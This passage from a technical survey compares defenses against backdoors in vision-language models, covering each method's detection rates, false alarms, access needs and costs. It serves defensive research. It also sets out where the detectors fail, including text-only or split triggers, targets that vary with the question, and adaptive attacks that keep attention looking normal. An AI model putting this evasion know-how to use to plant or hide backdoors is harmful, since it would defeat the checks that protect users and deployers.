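Niu and colleagues tested BDetCLIP on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, 30% of them with a trigger. They had backdoored a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Across three target classes and four patch or blended attacks, BDetCLIP's AUROC ranged from 0.930 to 0.993. TeCo, an older detector that corrupts each image in many ways and checks whether its label changes, did better against some blended triggers but worse on average. TeCo took more than ten hours to check all the images, compared with just over three minutes for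 BDetCLIP. BDetCLIP is faster because it embeds each image only once and compares it with text embeddings that the defender can compute in advance.

The irrelevant text has to be short. When Niu and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 30 words, AUROC for one blended attack fell from 0.887 to 0.644. A long irrelevant passage probably outweighs the class name, so even a triggered image no longer matches the text.

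BDetCLIP has more trouble detecting BadCLIP, which uses an optimized trigger. Its AUROC against this attack was 0.694, below the 0.794 of STRIP, an older image-only detector. CleanCLIP fine-tuning did not stop the attack, which still succeeded 90.2% of the time, but it made triggered inputs easier to detect, raising BDetCLIP's AUROC to 0.909.

To set the threshold, the defender computes the score for a small set of clean images and takes the lowest value. If future clean images resemble these, a new one scores below all n of them with probability 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 images. A larger set produces fewer false alarms, but it also lowers the threshold and lets more triggered images through. AUROC does not show how many triggered images get through at a given threshold.

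### BackdoorIDS: masking the picture step by step

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no text, so it also works for image encoders without a matching text encoder. It divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and hides them one at a time, in random order, until three quarters are hidden. The encoder embeds each masked version, about 190 per image.

The embedding of a clean picture changes gradually as a mask covers more of the picture. If the picture contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first because most of the picture has little effect on the encoder's output. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the content that is still visible.

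BackdoorIDS looks for this jump by clustering the embeddings. It first measures the average cosine distance between the first k = 5 embeddings, e₁ to e₅, and multiplies it by a scaling factor s:

$$r = s \cdot \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big[\, 1 - \cos(e_i, e_j) \,\big]$$

The result is the radius for DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links points lying close together in dense groups. The method flags an image as triggered if its embeddings form more than one cluster. With s = 50, the value for CLIP and LLaVA, a triggered image whose first embeddings differ by 0.001 gets a radius of 0.05, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. A clean image whose first embeddings differ by 0.006 gets a radius of 0.3, which is wide enough to keep its gradual changes in one cluster.

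The table shows the results when 5% of the test images had a trigger.

| Attack | Encoder | Test images | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | House numbers | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | Traffic signs | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 95.84% | 25.76% |
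| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's image encoder | COCO photographs | 97.00% | 23.78% |

Many of the Drupe triggers that BackdoorIDS missed did not work, which makes its lower detection rate for Drupe less concerning. The attack succeeded on 48.98% of the images it missed, compared with 89.51% of those it caught.

The false alarms are an obstacle to deployment. At the rates in the CLIP and LLaVA tests, a service that refused every flagged image would reject about a quarter of honest users' images. A coarser grid reduces the false alarms. With 8 × 8 patches, BackdoorIDS flagged only 6.67% of clean images in the ViT-B/32 test and still caught 86.4% of the triggered ones, using about a quarter as many masked copies. Many defenders would prefer that setting to the default.

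A detector that needs no clean data can still fail on heavily compressed images. Against BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, detection collapsed when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100, a level that heavily compressed web images can reach. Speed is less of a concern, since a check in the LLaVA test took 3.2 seconds, compared with the 9.9 seconds the model needed to process the image and write its answer.

### Trap on Text: replacing the question

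Trap on Text, by Rong and colleagues, is for generative VLMs. It keeps the image unchanged and replaces every token of the user's question with a random token from the model's vocabulary. The model answers both versions. A normal answer should change when the question becomes nonsense, but an answer that depends on an image trigger should not.

Trap on Text first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of at least L tokens. If they do, it compares the model's confidence in each answer, measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities. Lower entropy means higher confidence; BYE applies the same measure to attention. Trap on Text flags the input if the two averages differ by less than a threshold τ. It includes this second check because random words normally make a model less certain.

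In this invented example, the picture shows a dog on a beach, the question is "What is the dog carrying?", L is four words, and τ is 0.3.

| | Normal image | Image with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the question | "The dog is carrying a red ball." | "I can't answer this question." |
| Answer to random tokens | "Sandy shore with waves and sky." | "I can't answer this question." |
| Longest shared phrase | None | Five words |
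| Average entropy | 0.20, then 1.40 | 0.05, then 0.07 |
| Difference in entropy | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| Verdict | Clean | Triggered |

Rong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 on two question-answering datasets, ScienceQA and IconQA, and poisoned 10% of the examples with a patch or blended trigger and a fixed refusal. The attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without a defense and at most 0.30% of the time with Trap on Text, which changed clean accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. At a 1% poisoning rate, the patch attack still succeeded 4.77% of the time despite the defense.

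The datasets may partly explain why there were almost no false alarms. ScienceQA questions are multiple-choice, so a fine-tuned model can answer with a single letter. Two one-letter answers cannot share a phrase, so the first check would pass such an input automatically. Longer answers would be a harder test of the method.

Rong and colleagues present Trap on Text as a method that needs only the image, the question and the answer. That is true of its phrase check, but its entropy check also needs the next-token probabilities, which a service may not provide. The method requires one extra answer per input.

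### CLIPGuard and SRD: changing the image

A detector leaves the defender with a suspect input and no trustworthy answer. Input purification aims to recover one.

CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, finds suspicious parts of an image and repaints them. It works in four steps:

1. It covers each cell of a grid in turn and measures how far the image embedding moves.
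2. Where the movement is large, an existing segmentation model (SAM) outlines objects and shapes.
3. CLIPGuard repaints each outlined region and scores the effect. The score is a weighted sum of the change in the embedding and the drop in similarity to the captions that originally matched best.
4. It keeps the repainting for regions with high scores and gives the new image to CLIP.

The tests used a backdoored CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, four common attacks succeeded 98.41% of the time on average without a defense and 3.22% with CLIPGuard. Clean accuracy fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. With an 8 × 8 grid, which requires 64 masked copies, purification took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on larger images from a subset of ImageNet.

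The loss of accuracy probably occurs because the score does not always distinguish a trigger from the subject of the picture. In a clean photograph of a deer, covering the deer moves the embedding a long way and lowers the similarity to "a photo of a deer". A trigger has the same two effects. If CLIPGuard repaints the deer as grass, no later step can recover it.

SRD, a 2025 method by Xu, Liang and colleagues, trains an agent to choose how to perturb the image. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from rewards. SRD is input purification because the agent changes the input, although *PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, lists it among training-stage defenses. SRD also requires someone to train the agent beforehand.

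### CleanSight and PurMM: removing image tokens inside the model

Changing an image's pixels often fails to protect generative VLMs. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ZIP on a backdoored LLaVA. ZIP blurs an image and reconstructs it with an image generator, but a BadNets patch still worked 80.47% of the time on the VQAv2 question-answering set. The backdoor stopped working when they left the pixels alone and forced the model to spread its attention evenly over the image.

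Their explanation is that trigger regions "steal" attention from the question. Their method, CleanSight, measures this in three middle layers of the language model, where image and text information combine. For head h in layer ℓ, with a_j as the attention that the latest token pays to token j, the ratio is

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} a_j^{\ell,h}}$$

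CleanSight collects the ratios from all heads in the three layers and compares them with the means μ and standard deviations σ from 200 clean examples:

$$d = \left\lVert \frac{S-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

It flags an input whose d is above the 99th percentile of the clean examples. For flagged inputs only, it finds the image tokens that receive more than a tiny amount of attention from any head and blocks attention to them in all later layers and for the rest of the answer. BYE and TCAP also rely on unusual attention, but use it to screen training data.

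On LLaVA-1.5, CleanSight reduced the success rates of six attacks from 92% or more to at most 4.74% on two question-answering and two captioning datasets. TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer, was the hardest to stop on three of the four datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks that preserve the answer's meaning shift attention less.

Although described as selective, the blocking may remove much of the image. The threshold for blocking is an attention share of 0.0001. A head that spreads only 6% of its attention evenly across LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens exceeds that threshold for all of them. The model can still answer because its earlier layers have already taken in much of the image's information. In a separate test, a threshold ten times higher also reduced attack success to nearly zero.

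The appendix to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* tests CleanSight against attackers who know how it works. These attackers trained the model to keep the attention ratios normal, to keep d within the clean range, or to spread attention evenly over the image. CleanSight reduced attack success to zero in seven of the nine tests and to 7.4% in the worst. It also stopped three attacks completely on Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

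PurMM processes every input, without a separate detector. In each layer, it groups image tokens by the attention they receive and marks the group with the highest average. Triggers mainly attract attention in the deeper half of the model, so PurMM keeps a mark only if it is at or next to a position marked in that half. It then sets the embeddings of the tokens that are still marked to zero and has the model answer again.

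Jiang and colleagues tested this defense with a small black square as the trigger. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, attack success fell from 99.55% to 0.84%, and the model answered 83.94% of the triggered questions correctly, up from 0.35%. InternVL was harder to protect, and the attack still succeeded 31.52% of the time on IconQA and 27.30% on Flickr30k captioning.

### Refusing an input or cleaning it

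On InternVL with IconQA, Trap on Text stopped nearly all attacks, while PurMM let through almost a third. The triggers differed somewhat, but the comparison fits a general pattern in which a detector only has to flag an abnormal input, while a purifier also has to find the trigger and disable it.

*BackdoorIDS* compares defenses more directly on the BadCLIP model with ViT-B/32. Huang, Li and colleagues counted every flagged clean image as a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy from 61.39% to 46.92%. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 49.34%, with SampDetox, a purifier that adds noise to an image and then removes it. But the attack succeeded 46.57% of the time with SampDetox and 4.12% with BackdoorIDS.

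The main advantage of purification over refusing every triggered input is that the user still gets a usable answer. Someone whose photograph happens to contain the trigger, such as a common logo, still gets a description of it. An attacker also can't block other people from the service by putting the trigger on their images. Purification is also useful for a robot or vehicle that depends on a VLM, since it may have no safe way to refuse a camera frame.

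Purification can damage a clean input without anyone noticing. If a defense refuses an input instead, the user sees the refusal and can try another photograph or ask a person. But if a purifier erases a small tumor from a scan or a pedestrian from a street scene, the model may confidently describe what remains. PurMM exposes every clean input to this risk because its clustering always produces a group with the highest attention, even when there is no trigger. On ScienceQA, it reduced InternVL's clean accuracy from 97.92% to 90.33%.

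Combining detection with token blocking limits the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. CleanSight's clean score on VQAv2 was 62.63 for the BadNets model, almost the same as the 62.89 without a defense. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the detector and blocked tokens for every input, the score fell to 52.47. The detector's false positive rate for this attack was about 4%. At that rate, refusing flagged inputs would lower the score by about 2.5 points, while blocking their tokens would lower it by about 0.4 if the wrongly flagged inputs are typical.

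CleanSight did not preserve clean scores in every test, however. On a model backdoored with VLOOD, it reduced the clean score on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, from 66.54 to 53.26. With the same attack, the clean score on VQAv2 rose from 53.65 to 64.97. Both changes are hard to explain. Most of the published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 256 inputs, so differences of a few points mean little, but these two are too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

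### PRISM: an auditor outside the model

All the methods above that work without a trained agent rely on the suspect model's embeddings, answers or attention. An attacker who controls training can try to make these signals look normal. The adaptive attacks on CleanSight mostly failed, but better ones might succeed.

PRISM uses a separate VLM to audit a suspect classifier. Suppose the classifier labels the marked deer as a cat. If the auditor has never learned to associate the mark with cats, it will still recognize a deer, and the disagreement reveals the attack. Changing the classifier's internal behavior doesn't affect the auditor, so the attacker would need an input that misleads both models.

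This argument requires the classifier and the auditor to be independent. If both are built on the same poisoned encoder, they could make the same mistake. Shared training data can cause the same problem, as the accidental birthday-cake trigger suggests.

Ordinary errors can also cause disagreement. If a classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly and an auditor labels 80% correctly, their labels must differ on at least 10% of those images. An auditor that only compared labels would therefore raise many false alarms in specialized fields, such as satellite imagery, where a general VLM is weaker than the classifier it is checking.

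### When the trigger does not fix the answer

The idea behind these detectors can fail when a clean input is insensitive to the change the detector makes, or when a triggered input is sensitive to it.

Trap on Text may flag clean inputs in captioning, where the answer barely depends on how the request is worded. A model fine-tuned to write captions may produce one whatever text it receives. Given the dog picture, it might write "A brown dog runs along the beach" in response to both "Describe this picture" and the random tokens. If the entropy rose only from 0.5 to 0.7, the increase of 0.2 would be below the example's threshold of 0.3, and Trap on Text would flag the clean input. Rong and colleagues tested question answering but not captioning, where this problem is most likely.

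BackdoorIDS has a similar weakness with images. If a clean photograph shows one small object on a plain background, its embedding may barely change until the mask covers the object, and then change abruptly. Such images may account for some of its false alarms.

Trap on Text cannot detect text triggers because it replaces every token of the question, including the trigger. The model's second answer then differs from its first, and the input passes as clean. This is a serious gap, since text triggers were highly effective in the *BackdoorVLM* tests. A defender could keep the question and replace the image instead, but legitimate questions that need no image would then cause false alarms.

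BackdoorIDS does not use the question, so it cannot detect a text trigger either. CleanSight might detect one, because a text trigger could draw attention away from the image, and d increases when the ratios are unusually low as well as when they are unusually high. The warning would be useful, but the purification would be ineffective because CleanSight would block image tokens and leave the trigger in place.

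Rong and colleagues tested a trigger split between image and text by training LLaVA on a patch combined with the word "banana" at the end of the question. The attack succeeded only 32.02% of the time without a defense and 4.46% with Trap on Text. The patch alone was probably often enough to activate the backdoor, because if the model had needed both parts, replacing the question would have disabled the backdoor and hidden it from the detector. A trigger that strictly requires both parts might therefore escape detection.

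The hardest case for Trap on Text is a target that varies with the question. An attacker might train a model to choose a wrong option whenever the trigger appears, or to give a plausible but false description of whatever the user asks about. The trigger then sets a rule rather than a fixed answer, so random tokens would produce a different answer, as they do for a clean image. Rong and colleagues tested an attacker who used several paraphrases of one refusal, and the patch attack succeeded only 3.78% of the time. But paraphrases of a refusal share a meaning and many phrases, while answers to different questions may share neither.

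Detectors that examine the image encoder or attention have a better chance here, because they don't rely on the final answer repeating. BackdoorIDS could still detect a jump in the embedding if the backdoor is in the encoder, but not if it is only in the projector or language model, because the encoder's embeddings are then normal. CleanSight could work if the trigger attracts enough attention, although its results against TrojVLM suggest that attacks with more natural answers leave a weaker signal.

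If a model writes out its reasoning, an attacker can target that too. A trigger could corrupt an intermediate step, and otherwise normal reasoning would then lead the model to a false answer. A detector published in October 2026 looks for reasoning chains hijacked in this way. Comparing only final answers would work poorly, because a corrupted chain can lead to a different answer for every question.

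### What each method requires

None of these methods needs the original training data or changes the model's weights. They differ mainly in how much of the running model the defender needs to see and how much work they add per input.

| Method | Result | Internal access | Clean data and helpers | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | Verdict | Image and text embeddings | A small clean set for the threshold; a language model to write class descriptions | Comparisons with stored text embeddings |
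| BackdoorIDS | Verdict | Image embeddings | None | About 190 masked copies |
| Trap on Text | Verdict | Answers and next-token probabilities | None | One extra answer |
| CLIPGuard | Repainted image | Image and text embeddings | Segmentation and inpainting tools | 64 masked copies with an 8 × 8 grid, plus repainting |
| CleanSight | Verdict, and an answer with suspicious tokens blocked | Attention, with the ability to change it | 200 clean examples | A check during the normal answer |
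| PurMM | New answer | Attention in every layer, with the ability to change image embeddings | None | One extra answer |

SRD also needs a trained agent, and PRISM needs a second VLM that the defender trusts.

A method marked "None" in the clean data column may still need tuning. Trap on Text needs values for L and τ, and BackdoorIDS uses a scaling factor of 5 for small ResNets but 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. A defender without any clean inputs can copy the published settings but cannot check how many honest users' inputs those settings would reject.

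## What internal access, clean data and training dependency mean in practice

Defenders often can't tell from labels such as "black-box" and "no clean data needed" whether they can run a method. BackdoorIDS and Trap on Text work without a model's weights. But BackdoorIDS uses image embeddings, which a chat service has no reason to return, and Trap on Text uses the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A customer who receives only written answers can't run either method in full. Rating each requirement on a scale with several levels shows such limits better than a yes or no.

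### Degrees of access, clean data and training

A defender's access to the model can range, from lowest to highest, from output text or predicted labels, through scores or embeddings and activations, to weights and gradients. A defender at one level can usually do everything the lower levels allow.

Access to the training data should be classified separately from access to the model. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoor triggers in speech, uses a common three-level scale that combines them. White-box defenses have the training data and the model's internals, gray-box defenses have only the internals, and black-box defenses have only the outputs. CASCADE fits none of these levels because it uses the training set but nothing from the model it protects, which the defender has not trained yet. *STEP* also distinguishes a stricter kind of black-box access, called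 hard-label, in which the service returns a predicted class without a confidence score.

Whether reading embeddings requires internal access depends on the model. A dual encoder normally outputs embeddings, so a company that sells access to CLIP may well return them. In a generative VLM, they are intermediate values that the user never sees. BackdoorIDS can therefore check inputs to a CLIP service from outside if the service returns embeddings, but for a model like LLaVA it needs access to the image encoder.

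Some methods must also change what happens inside the model. CleanSight blocks attention to certain image tokens, so a service that only displayed attention maps would not support it. IBD-PSC, a detector for classifiers, needs only predicted labels as output, but the defender must be able to scale the model's parameters.

Some defenses need no clean data, while others need unlabeled images, labeled images or matched image-text pairs. The source of the data can matter more than the amount, but HalluProbe works with almost any photographs. In one test on a model with the target "dog", its amplified scores ranked "dog" first even for pictures of a cat and a bear cub. EntropyScan also works with images from different sources. When Ge and colleagues replaced its clean images with ones from two other collections, the AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.91. Using 100 or 1,000 images instead of 200 also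 made little difference.

DeDe, another detector for image encoders, is much more demanding. It trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings and flags inputs that the decoder reconstructs badly. Huang and colleagues note in their BackdoorIDS paper that DeDe's success depends heavily on how closely the decoder's training images resemble the encoder's. A defender who doesn't know what the encoder was trained on can't easily meet that condition, no matter how many clean images they have.

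The training scale runs from no training to optimizing a trigger, training a helper model, fine-tuning the suspect model, and controlling the original training run. This order reflects how much control the defender needs and is a poor guide to computing time. MNTD, an older scanner, never changes the suspect model, but it trains a helper to tell backdoored models from clean ones. According to Feng and colleagues, it needs 2,048 examples of each, and backdooring one encoder by contrastive learning takes 48 hours. If training a clean encoder takes as long, building the full set would take about 22 years on the same equipment. DECREE optimizes a trigger in 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

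### Sixteen methods on the scales

The entries below follow the procedure each method carries out, which can differ from the label in its paper's abstract.

| Method | Access to the model | Training set | Clean data | Training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | None; embeddings from a separate CLIP | Yes | None | Control of the original run | A trusted CLIP and captioning model |
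| DAO | Image embeddings | Yes | None | Control of the original run, twice | None |
| BYE | Attention | Yes | None | Control of the fine-tuning run, twice | None |
| SafeCLIP | Weights and gradients | Yes | None | Control of the original run | None |
| RobustIT | Weights and gradients of the adapter and word embeddings | Yes | None | Control of the tuning run | A clean image encoder and language model |
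| CleanCLIP | Weights and gradients | No | 100,000 to 500,000 matched pairs | Fine-tuning | None |
| GARD | Weights and gradients | No | 20,000 labeled images | Fine-tuning | None |
| OrthoPurify | Weights | No | 64 examples with answers | Eight steps on a clean copy | The pretrained weights |
| DECREE | Weights and gradients | No | Unlabeled images | Optimizing a trigger | None |
| EntropyScan | Attention | No | 200 images | None | The official model |
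| HalluProbe | Next-token scores | No | 100 unlabeled images | None | Known backdoored checkpoints, to set the threshold |
| BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings | No | A small set, to set the threshold | None | Class names and a language model |
| BackdoorIDS | Image embeddings | No | None | None | About 190 encodings per query |
| Trap on Text | Next-token probabilities | No | None, but an entropy threshold to choose | None | A second answer per query |
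| CLIPGuard | Image and text embeddings | No | None, but a threshold for each dataset | None | Segmentation and inpainting tools |
| CleanSight | Attention, with the ability to change it | No | 200 examples | None | None |

None of the 16 methods runs in full with access only to the model's output text. Every method that needs no clean data either uses the training set or works on one query at a time.

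DECREE's entry in the training set column needs a qualification. Feng and colleagues mostly ran it on images from the encoder's own pretraining data, using less than 10% of that data. But CLIP's pretraining data is not public, so they used other images to scan the 72 backdoored CLIP encoders in their tests, and DECREE detected 69 of them.

### Black-box and white-box labels

Rong and colleagues describe Trap on Text as suited to black-box settings, but only its phrase test can run on the answer text alone. Its entropy test sums over the whole vocabulary at every step of the answer, so it would only be approximate if a service returned just the five most likely tokens.

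A customer without the probabilities could run the phrase test alone. But in Rong and colleagues' experiments, only the two tests together gave consistently good results across models, datasets and attacks. The paper also doesn't give a value for the entropy threshold or explain how to choose one. The natural way would be to measure how much entropy changes on clean inputs, but that would require the clean reference data the method is supposed to do without.

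The defender in their scenario is the company that fine-tunes the model for a customer. It already has the weights, the probabilities and the customer's training data, so it can run the entropy test. The black-box label suggests a user outside the company, who would have the most trouble running the method.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* calls CLIPGuard "fully black-box" and says it needs no clean validation data. The method reads embeddings and similarity scores, so it is suited to a CLIP service that returns them but can't be used with one that returns only a label. CLIPGuard also uses a dataset-dependent threshold to decide which parts of an image to examine, and a second threshold to decide which regions to repaint. A defender with a new kind of image has to set both, and clean examples are the obvious source for those values.

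Niu and colleagues define black-box access for BDetCLIP in the same way, as the ability to obtain embeddings from the encoder. They mention only in an appendix that they need a small clean set for the threshold. Their main results are AUROC values, which don't depend on a threshold.

HalluProbe's label, by contrast, overstates the access it needs. Guo and colleagues assume white-box access, including the model's parameters, but their formula uses only next-token scores for a clean and a noisy image, and no step needs a gradient. The method could work through a service that returned scores for all tokens and let the user supply the beginning of the answer. EntropyScan's paper also assumes white-box access, although the method only reads attention as the model processes an image. DECREE does need gradients, so "white-box" covers three different levels of access in these papers.

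Guo and colleagues also say that HalluProbe needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. This is true of the scan, but they chose the threshold of 0.023 on a separate set of LLaVA-NeXT checkpoints that included known BadNets backdoors, and somebody had to make those checkpoints first.

The choice of calibration models seems to matter little. The best thresholds Guo and colleagues calculated for 18 combinations of model and attack all fell between 0.018 and 0.027. When they calibrated on a different attack, accuracy on LLaVA-NeXT changed by at most about four percentage points, or two verdicts out of 48. A defender can probably use the published threshold for word-replacement attacks like those tested, but nobody knows whether it works for a backdoor that produces refusals.

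DECREE uses images alone, and its trigger search requires gradients. A defender could try to estimate the gradients from many queries, but Feng and colleagues did not test that. The CLIPGuard paper nevertheless lists DECREE among black-box defenses and incorrectly says that it clusters the embeddings of altered image-text pairs. The BackdoorIDS paper places DECREE among methods that rely on the training data, although DECREE succeeded in tests with other images.

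The abstract of the CLIPGuard paper counts CleanCLIP among "existing black-box defenses", but the related-work section and experiments call it white-box. The white-box label is correct because CleanCLIP fine-tunes both encoders. The same paper describes PAR, another fine-tuning repair, as a method that adapts prompts. Defenders should therefore take a method's requirements from the procedure in its original paper, since descriptions in competing papers can be wrong.

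### Requirements the three scales omit

EntropyScan needs a trusted reference model, the official model of the same architecture, which is harder to replace than its 200 clean images. Tests show that images from other collections also work. But if a supplier trained the architecture from scratch, no official version exists, and more clean images can't make up for that. AMDET, PSR and OrthoPurify have the same problem when no earlier version of the model is available.

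**Helper models.** BDetCLIP uses a language model to write class descriptions. This model runs only before deployment, and a person can read all of its output. CLIPGuard uses one model to outline regions of each suspect image and, for larger images, another to repaint them. For small images, it fills the gaps with a fixed formula based on neighboring pixels. CLIPGuard's helper models run while the system is in use, so an attacker who had also tampered with the segmentation model might be able to hide the trigger from it.

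A method can sometimes work with less help than its standard version uses. When Niu and colleagues replaced BDetCLIP's accurate class descriptions with the plain template "A photo of a", its average AUROC for one target class fell only from 0.964 to 0.928. Leaving out the irrelevant sentences lowered it more, to 0.862. Those sentences are short and have no special content, so a defender with a few dozen classes could write them by hand.

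Guo and colleagues use a different set of requirements to compare defenses. Their table shows whether each method needs the fine-tuning data, extra training, or a triggered input, which is one that activates the backdoor. They mark BYE and TCAP as needing the data and a triggered input, SRD as needing all three, Trap on Text as needing only a triggered input, and HalluProbe as needing none.

The triggered-input column separates methods that can examine an idle checkpoint from those that can only react to an attack. This requirement does not burden the defender in the same way as those in the other two columns, because a detector that checks live queries gets its triggered inputs from the attacker. It becomes an obstacle only when someone wants to use such a detector to approve a model before deployment. Guo and colleagues tested Trap on Text in that role, and they had to supply triggered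 inputs that a real auditor would not have.

Their table has no column for clean images, access to next-token scores or calibration checkpoints, all of which HalluProbe needs. Wang and colleagues' comparison table for STEP also has no column for clean data. Its four columns record whether a detector is black-box, avoids retraining, works with hard labels and makes no assumption about the type of trigger. STEP meets all four conditions, but it also needs benign recordings to train two anomaly detectors.

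**Time per query.** A model scan runs once, while an input check runs at every query. HalluProbe's scan takes about 32 minutes, or roughly two milliseconds per query if the model then answers a million queries. Over those million queries, BDetCLIP would add about an hour of computing, CLIPGuard about 11 days at 0.95 seconds per image, and BackdoorIDS about 37 days at the speed of its LLaVA test. These figures come from different hardware, but the differences are too large for hardware to explain. These differences don't show up on any of the three scales, since all of these methods count as needing no training.

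### Whether dropping one requirement adds another

The comparison table suggests that when a defense drops one requirement, it usually adds another. We can expect this of detectors because they look for abnormal behavior and so need a standard of what is normal. That standard can come from clean data, a trusted model, the rest of a training set, or altered copies of the same input. A method that gives up one of these sources has to use another.

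Several methods avoid one requirement by taking on another. DAO must first train on the whole suspect dataset, while CASCADE avoids this training by relying on trusted models. HalluProbe doesn't need the official model that EntropyScan requires, but it does need a threshold calibrated on known backdoors, and its scan takes far longer. Ge and colleagues made such an exchange deliberately when they adapted BYE to examine finished models, replacing the poisoned training set with a clean reference model and clean images.

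BackdoorIDS is the most promising counterexample among the detectors. It needs only embeddings, with no clean data, training or helper model, because it derives its standard of normal behavior from masked copies of the input. However, it needs about 190 encodings per query, and it flagged about a quarter of clean images in the CLIP and LLaVA tests. A defender with an unusual encoder would still need clean images to check the scaling factor.

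SCALE-UP, an older detector, is a harder case for the argument because it is also fast. It brightens an image by multiplying its pixel values and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. It meets all four conditions in the STEP table, and in the BDetCLIP experiments it checked 50,000 images in about nine minutes. But its average AUROC for the three target classes was 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for BDetCLIP. TeCo, which also works with labels alone, reached 0.88 to 0.95 but was far slower.

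Whether these methods are counterexamples to the argument depends on what counts as a requirement. If only access, clean data and training count, BackdoorIDS and SCALE-UP are both counterexamples. If computing time also counts, only SCALE-UP is. Counting accuracy too would make SCALE-UP consistent with the argument, but then almost any weakness could count as a requirement, and no method could ever be a counterexample. It is more informative to fix the list of requirements in advance and report accuracy separately.

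Repairs provide clearer counterexamples. GARD and InverTune have the same kinds of requirements, but GARD needed less than half as many clean images, took less than half the time, and left lower attack success rates in the ViT-B/32 comparison. That comparison comes from the GARD paper itself, but a second example comes from separate papers. OrthoPurify and PSR both need pretrained weights, but OrthoPurify achieved slightly better results with a quarter of the clean examples.

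Both improvements came from a better account of how a backdoor works, not from an extra requirement. The substitution argument therefore describes a common pattern among detectors, but not a minimum requirement for all defenses.

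## How far published results can be compared

One team tested GARD and InverTune on the same backdoored models, so a reader can rank the two. Most published scores can't be compared this way because they measure different things. Screening is scored per training example, model detection per model, and inference-time detection per request. Repairs have no detection score, and researchers judge them by the remaining attack success rate (ASR) and clean performance. CASCADE's AUROC of 0.987 can't be ranked against CLIP-Inspector's 0.973, because the first measures how well poisoned pairs are separated from clean ones and the second how well backdoored classifiers are separated from clean ones.

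A method can also score poorly when researchers test it on a task it does not perform. Chen and colleagues scored SafeCLIP as a detector of poisoned pairs. Its average AUROC was only 0.70, and catching every poisoned pair meant flagging 61.93% of the clean ones. Most of these false positives are part of the design, because SafeCLIP keeps learning from the pairs it flags instead of deleting them.

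Researchers can compare defenses from different groups by using each one to produce a finished model. Chen and colleagues did this for nine attacks on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Defense | Group | Average ASR | Average ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.37% | 58.90% |
| CleanCLIP | Repair | 19.74% | 54.32% |
| RoCLIP | Robust training | 7.26% | 45.11% |
| CleanerCLIP | Repair | 6.48% | 52.72% |
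| DAO | Data screening | 3.71% | 56.07% |
| InverTune | Repair | 0.46% | 55.92% |
| CASCADE | Data screening | 0.12% | 58.17% |

The ranking depends partly on the choice of attacks. RoCLIP has the fifth-lowest average ASR of the six defenses, mainly because BadCLIP still succeeded against it 47.20% of the time. Without BadCLIP, RoCLIP's average would be about 2.3%, the third-lowest and ahead of DAO. The table also comes from CASCADE's own developers.

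Such a table can include inference-time detectors if researchers count every flagged input as a refusal, as the BackdoorIDS paper did, but it can't include model detectors, because they produce neither a model nor an answer.

### What a false alarm costs

CASCADE had an average false positive rate of 5.79% at the threshold that caught every poisoned image-caption pair. If a developer screened a million pairs at that rate and 0.5% were poisoned, the screen would remove all 5,000 poisoned pairs and about 57,600 of the 995,000 clean ones, so about 8% of the removed pairs would be poisoned.

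That may be tolerable in pretraining, because more than 937,000 clean pairs remain. The loss matters more if the discarded pairs share a subject.

The same error rates have very different consequences when triggered requests and backdoored checkpoints are rarer. The table assumes that one request in 10,000 carries a trigger and one checkpoint in 1,000 has a backdoor.

| Items checked | Bad items, all caught | Clean items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
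|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 training pairs | 5,000 | About 57,600 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 user requests | 100 | About 57,900 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 checkpoints | 10 | About 580 | 1.7% |

When a defense screens user requests, each false alarm means an honest user gets a refusal or a purifier alters a harmless picture. Staff reviewing one flagged request a minute would need about 970 hours per million requests. In a model library, a false alarm can get a usable model removed and cast suspicion on its makers. Clearing the model takes an investigation, which may not be able to prove that the model is clean.

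A second check can reduce false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into computer systems), gives an example in which 5% of the items are bad. The first check catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the good items, so only 14% of its flags are correct. A second check, run only on the flagged items, catches 85% of the remaining bad items and has a 10% false positive rate. Together, the two checks raise the share of correct flags to 57% but catch only about 77% of the bad items.

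The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Two scanners that both examine attention in the same model probably don't, so a defender should pair methods that use different evidence.

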